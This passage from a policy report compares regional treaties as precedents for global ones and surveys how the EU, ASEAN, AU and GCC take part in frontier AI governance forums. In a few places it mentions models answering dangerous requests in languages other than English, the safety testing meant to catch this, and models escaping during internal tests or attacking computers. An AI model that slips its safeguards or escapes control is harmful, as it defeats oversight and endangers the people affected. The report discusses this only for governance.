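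But the regional protocol did not cause the global talks. The UN's environment programme asked for an assessment of the twelve substances in 1995 and called for treaty negotiations in 1997, both before governments adopted the protocol. The first global session opened in Montreal five days after the ceremony in Aarhus, and many of the same governments took part in both. According to a European Commission proposal (2003), EU governments authorised the Commission to join the global talks in 1998, and delegates adopted the Stockholm Convention on 22 May 2001.

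The global negotiators also could not learn from the protocol in operation, because it entered into force only in October 2003. The region gave them technical help in the form of a list, a set of scientific criteria and experts who had already argued about both. They had to settle other questions themselves, above all how to pay for compliance in poorer countries. The secretariats of the two systems still cooperate regularly, according to the Basel Convention's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution and its Protocol*.

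It also helped that rich countries had already banned or restricted many of the twelve chemicals, so few companies there had much to lose.

#### Mercury, lead and cadmium

The heavy metals protocol covered mercury, lead and cadmium, but only mercury later got a global treaty of its own, the Minamata Convention. This suggests that regional rules alone are not enough to produce a global agreement. National bans and a UN-backed partnership with industry ended the use of lead in petrol worldwide by 2021, without a global treaty on lead.

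Politics outside the region explains the mercury treaty better. The United States had preferred voluntary measures for years, but in February 2009 it dropped its opposition to a binding treaty. China and India then agreed to negotiate, and the UN Environment Programme's Governing Council approved talks the same month. Governments adopted the convention in October 2013, fifteen years after the regional protocol, and it entered into force in 2017.

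The regional protocol probably contributed some technical experience, especially in controlling emissions from power stations and factories. But the Minamata Convention also covers mercury mining and small-scale gold mining, in which miners use mercury to separate gold from ore. This kind of gold mining is one of the largest sources of mercury pollution worldwide and hardly exists in most of Europe. The fact that the protocol came first is therefore weak evidence that it shaped the convention.

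### Data protection: an open treaty that stayed small

In January 1981, the Council of Europe opened for signature Convention 108, the first binding international agreement on data protection. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU and now has 46 members. Each party to the convention must write its principles into national law, including that data be collected fairly and for a stated purpose, and that people can see and correct their records. In return, parties generally may not block data transfers to one another on privacy grounds alone.

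Countries outside Europe can join if the Council of Europe invites them, but none did for over thirty years. Uruguay was the first, in 2013. By 2025 seven more had followed:

- **Africa:** Mauritius, Senegal, Tunisia, Cabo Verde and Morocco
- **Latin America:** Mexico and Argentina

Including the European parties, the total was 55. Five members of the African Union had joined, but no ASEAN or GCC state had, nor had the United States, China, India or Japan.

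The Council of Europe updated the treaty in 2018. The new version, Convention 108+, requires companies and public bodies to report serious data breaches and gives people a right to learn the reasoning behind automated decisions about them. It also sets up reviews of whether parties comply. At first, every party had to ratify it before it could take effect. Since October 2023, 38 ratifications have been enough, but in 2025 it was still a few short. An open treaty can become harder to revise as it grows, because each new member also has to approve the changes.

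#### Why no universal treaty followed

Joining Convention 108 brings a country less than the convention's text suggests. The text promises free transfers of data between parties, but the GDPR's stricter test applies to data leaving the EU. Membership counts in a country's favour but does not secure an adequacy decision. Senegal has been a party since 2016 and has no such decision. Argentina and Uruguay each have one, but both got it before they joined the convention.

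The largest outsiders also had little reason to join. The United States protects personal data through separate laws for fields such as health and credit, and its government values access to data for intelligence work. China's data law leaves the state wide powers. A treaty that both could sign would probably be weaker than EU law, and the EU does not need one when it can negotiate with one country at a time. The EU was best placed to promote a global rule, but its strong regional rule may therefore have made a global one less attractive to it.

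The UN General Assembly adopted non-binding guidelines on computerised personal data in 1990. In 2005, data protection regulators from many countries called for a binding UN treaty, but governments have not negotiated one.

Convention 108 still had some influence. Its principles spread through the EU's 1995 directive, which according to its preamble gave them substance and amplified them, and then entered national laws on several continents. As a result, many countries now have similar principles without a treaty between them. Like Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is open to countries outside the Council.

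### Which conditions were present

The table applies the four conditions from the theory of regional agreements to each case, with trade and pollution divided because their results differed.

| Regional rule | Compatible definitions | Open to outsiders | Easy to revise | States that mattered took part globally | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade deals | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Smaller global tariff cuts on the same goods |
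| Latin American free trade areas | Yes | No | Yes, for tariffs on outsiders | Not needed; each country acted alone | Lower tariffs for outsiders |
| Euratom inspections | Only after long talks | No | Partly; reform took until 1992 | Yes; Washington and Moscow both wanted the NPT | Global inspection with a regional partner |
| POPs protocol | Yes | No | Partly | Mostly; the US negotiated but never ratified | Stockholm Convention |
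| Heavy metals protocol | Partly | No | Partly | For mercury, from 2009 | Minamata Convention; nothing similar for lead or cadmium |
| Convention 108 | Partly; EU law is stricter | Yes, by invitation | No | No | Eight parties from outside Europe by 2025, no universal treaty |

Open membership had less effect than the theory predicts. Convention 108, the only regional rule in the table that countries elsewhere in the world could join, did not lead to a universal treaty. The regional systems that preceded the NPT and the two pollution treaties were closed to outside countries, but the major powers supported global talks. Once those talks began, compatible definitions such as the POPs list helped, and incompatible inspection systems delayed the nuclear negotiations by years.

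Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, however, and because several conditions change at once, we cannot tell how much each contributed. The cases are also not a random sample, since historians write much more about regional agreements that had consequences than about those that governments forgot. Adding other cases could change the pattern. For example, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime was as open as Convention 108 and attracted more members, but Russia disliked it and promoted a UN treaty as an alternative. The global agreement that followed was partly a reaction against the regional one.

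Frontier AI changes faster than any of these fields. Nine years passed between the signing of the NPT and the start of the Euratom agreement, but a nuclear reactor in 1977 still worked much like one in 1968. An AI agreement that took as long would apply to models its drafters had never seen. This is a reason to copy the POPs negotiators, who agreed on criteria for adding substances as well as on a first list.

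Because only a few companies develop frontier AI, an agreement on it should be easier to negotiate and monitor than one on mercury, which millions of small-scale miners use. But this concentration also gives those companies and their governments more power to refuse. The makers of the original POPs were mostly defending old products that many countries had already banned, while AI developers are defending their newest and most valuable ones, and their governments see AI as a source of national power.

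Nuclear weapons were at least as important to national power as AI is, and governments still accepted inspectors, partly because the inspectors had something definite to count. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since an inspector could count them in a data centre. The inspector could then roughly estimate the largest model the owner could train there, but could not tell from the count whether the model was safe.

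## How the blocs take part in global talks on frontier AI

Governments discuss frontier AI in several global forums, but none of these can yet order a developer to test or withhold a model. The EU usually takes part as a bloc. ASEAN, the AU and the GCC mostly leave participation to their members, and none of the four blocs takes part in the talks between the United States and China.

| Forum | What it can produce | EU | ASEAN | AU | GCC |
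|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | A summary with no legal force | Joint statement, plus members | Members only | Members, some backing an African Group statement | Members only |
| AI summits | Voluntary declarations | Signs as a bloc, alongside members | Some members | Commission signed in Paris; some members | Some members |
| Network of safety institutes | Shared testing methods | AI Office, plus France | Singapore | Kenya | None |
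| Council of Europe AI convention | Binding duties, once in force | Ratified as a bloc | Not yet eligible | Not yet eligible | Not yet eligible |
| US–China talks | Whatever the two agree | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, so no bloc has a seat. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel warned that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

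Governments meet in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which covers only civilian AI. It has no regulatory powers, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026). Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and the second is scheduled for 3–4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue has no mandate beyond the New York session. Extending it would take another General Assembly decision, in which the 98 votes of the blocs' members could matter a great deal.

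#### Who spoke for whom

The Geneva rules gave each country three minutes to speak and each group five. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, spoke for the EU and all its members. Germany endorsed that statement, and several other members made their own as well.

Nobody spoke for ASEAN, the AU or the GCC in the government plenaries. All three could have asked to speak, since they have UN observer status and eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists organisations with that status among those allowed to attend.

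Four ASEAN members spoke, each with a different emphasis. On the first day, Cambodia asked for cooperation on monitoring incidents, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The UN's automatic transcript of the second day, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, records Indonesia asking for "capacity before compliance", Singapore describing its work on standard tests for generative AI, and Thailand offering itself as a sandbox for global rules. By speaking separately, the four countries got twelve minutes instead of five, but the EU's example shows that members can speak for themselves and still have a joint statement.

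The Gulf states also promoted separate projects. Qatar announced its own global initiative on AI, Saudi Arabia offered to be the UN's partner in widening access, and the UAE described its investments in AI infrastructure abroad. Bahrain cited the GCC's ethics manual, but it is leading early work on a global AI treaty study with the Digital Cooperation Organization, a separate intergovernmental body.

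African governments came closer to a common position. Lesotho and Uganda endorsed a statement by the African Group, the UN caucus of African states, which has nearly the same members as the AU but is a separate body. African speakers still disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles were not enough and asked for rules that could be audited. Most others focused on electricity, computing power and skills.

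All the UN members in ASEAN, the AU and the GCC also belong to the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries. In Geneva, Uruguay spoke for the group and China, and called AI "first and foremost a development issue". Its four priorities were building capacity, funding that work, turning the Dialogue's discussions into action, and coordinating UN bodies. They did not include common tests for frontier models. The three blocs' members were therefore represented collectively, but mainly on development.

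Governments' written submissions followed the same pattern. The ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (ITU, 2026). The two aims overlap, because a country without specialists cannot check a developer's safety claims. But governments can also spend training budgets on work unrelated to safety, such as farming software.

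#### Whose wording survived

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened the Dialogue by asking for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to evaluate their risks. The co-chairs afterwards identified four areas of emerging agreement, listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's benefits and wider effects, unequal resources, human rights and children's safety, and international cooperation. None of the four mentions frontier systems or common evaluations.

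The EU had little more success with its own call for timely information-sharing about frontier AI. The call is a sentence in the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), but it is missing from the UN's transcript of Viola's speech, perhaps because Viola cut it to save time. The idea does not appear in the four areas either.

The co-chairs' call to build "capacity, not access alone" is much closer to the Group of 77's statement. But the scientific panel's report had made the same argument, so the wording could have come from either. The co-chairs also endorsed "inclusive and interoperable approaches". Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands had all argued for interoperability over uniform rules, but the organisers had put the phrase the co-chairs used in the plenary's title before anyone spoke.

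Regions also borrow wording from the UN. In January 2026 the ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' *Joint Statement on Promoting Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cited a General Assembly resolution whose title also uses the words "safe, secure and trustworthy". Similar language in regional and global documents is therefore poor evidence that a region influenced the UN.

### The AI summits

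A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host sets the agenda, and each government chooses whether to sign the final declaration. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027.

The Bletchley Declaration dealt directly with frontier AI and warned of possible "catastrophic" harm. The United States, China and the EU all signed it, and so did some members of every bloc:

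- six EU members
- Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore from ASEAN
- Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda from the AU
- Saudi Arabia and the UAE from the GCC

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, two of them Emirati, promised to publish limits on the risks they would accept from their models. China did not sign the ministers' statement there, though a Chinese developer joined the company commitments.

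The AU acted as a bloc in Paris in February 2025, when its Commission signed the declaration alongside the EU, China and India. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Cambodia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and the UAE signed individually, but ASEAN and the GCC did not sign as blocs. The declaration was mostly about access, sustainability and work, so the AU Commission's signature is weak evidence of its position on frontier safety. About twice as many governments signed in Paris as at Bletchley, but they agreed to much less about dangerous models.

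### The network of safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models. Their network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network compares methods and runs joint tests, but it cannot force a developer to cooperate or to delay a release.

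The EU takes part through its AI Office, and France has its own seat. Germany told the UN Dialogue that it would also set up an institute and connect it to international networks. Singapore and Kenya are the only founding members from ASEAN and the AU, and they represent themselves rather than their blocs. China and the GCC states were not founding members.

In 2025 Singapore and Kenya took part in a joint exercise, led by Singapore, that tested models in ten languages, including Malay and Swahili. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, so testers who work only in English could miss the problem. The exercise is evidence that countries without frontier developers can improve safety tests, though it did not check whether a government or company was keeping a promise.

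Tanner and colleagues describe a US policy change that may make the network less important. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead that work, while the standards agency that houses the American testing institute only advises. The institute has testing agreements with five leading developers, but Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the new arrangement will use those agreements. If it does not, some of the most important information about new models may never reach the network.

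### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. Eunews (2024) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU among the first to sign. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Council of Europe's count from that summer includes only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026.

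The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect at the start of the first month after a three-month wait. In summer 2026 it had one ratification, so it was not in force.

The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five the convention needs to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from member states. Because the EU joined on behalf of its 27 members, they do not need to ratify separately. This leaves fewer countries to supply the three, which will probably have to come from the Council's 19 members outside the EU, such as Norway or the United Kingdom.

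This delay also affects the other blocs. For now, only the Council's members, the EU and the eleven other countries that helped to draft the convention can sign it, and none of the eleven belongs to ASEAN, the AU or the GCC. The Council of Europe explains that countries elsewhere become eligible once the convention takes effect.

#### Companies and national security

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's main duties or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. The Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) records that Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, and that the EU made its own declaration on private companies. The EU already regulates these companies through the AI Act. A frontier developer's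 duties could therefore differ widely from one party to another.

Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. Research and development are also exempt until a system becomes available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that escaped during an internal test might therefore fall outside the convention, much as some lawyers argue it falls outside the AI Act.

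The convention is the clearest case of EU ideas entering a wider agreement. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as bringing existing EU policies into an international framework. Like the AI Act, the convention requires risk assessment, and it makes governments consider banning some uses. But it leaves out the EU's frontier rules, with no training threshold for systemic-risk models and no duty to test them for dangerous abilities.

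### Rival invitations from Washington and Beijing

ASEAN acts as a group more readily when it meets one outside power at a time. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2026), told a Chinese-hosted forum in July that ASEAN and China could coordinate more closely on standards and safety norms. Kao also wanted a "broader coalition" to shape AI governance, not just the largest powers. However, the secretary-general cannot commit ASEAN's members to a policy.

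The United States has courted ASEAN too. CAND's *US, ASEAN hold first ministerial meeting on artificial intelligence* reports that the US official Jacob Helberg presented Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, at the meeting. The EU joined it as a bloc in June 2026, and Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined separately. Singapore, Qatar and the UAE had already joined as individual states.

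China is building its own coalition through the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed the agreement to establish it. China also supports the UN as the main forum for AI governance, while the American delegate in Geneva argued that only voluntary cooperation between government and industry could keep up with the technology. These differences make it harder for ASEAN or the GCC to agree on a common position, because their members may want both American chips and Chinese models.

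### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

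The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements that followed. Because the reported agreement concerns military decisions, it would not require a company to test a commercial model before release, even if both governments keep to it.

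The incident channel could do more for frontier safety, since either government could use it to warn the other about a stolen or escaped model. Its usefulness will depend on what counts as an incident and how quickly officials have to report it. Neither government appears to have published those terms or said whether it would pass warnings on to other countries. If a model from an American laboratory attacked computers in Europe, the EU might still have to rely on the developer's report under the AI Act.

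### Does a frontier agreement need the blocs?

One argument for regarding regional rules as secondary is that the blocs have little computing power. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for all other countries, including every member of the four blocs. A few companies also hold most of the technical knowledge. The leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch at their summit in June 2026.

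Some smaller states accept part of this argument. Somalia's minister told the UN Dialogue that no country or regional bloc could govern AI effectively alone. But the minister concluded that everyone should take part in global rules, not that two countries should write them.

The opposing case begins with legitimacy. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that "a handful of large economies" should not decide alone. Turobov and colleagues add that regional forums gain power by bringing rivals together, even when the forums do not own the technology. The United States and China have both worked to win ASEAN's support, which suggests that they value it. But they have mostly offered investment, technology and training, so their efforts are weak evidence that they need ASEAN for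 a safety agreement.

There is stronger evidence that blocs can influence frontier AI through their markets than through their data centres. The EU's AI Office is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic without waiting for the United States or China to agree, while the Gulf governments have not yet used their data centres to demand safety tests.

Regional partners might also help verify an agreement by supplying testers whom both the United States and China trust. So far, neither country is known to have asked a bloc or one of its members to check the other's frontier models.

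An agreement on frontier AI needs both the United States and China, but a deal between the two would not automatically bind Mistral in France or a company that trained a model in the Gulf. Other governments would have to apply it too, and they would probably be more willing to do so if they had helped write it.
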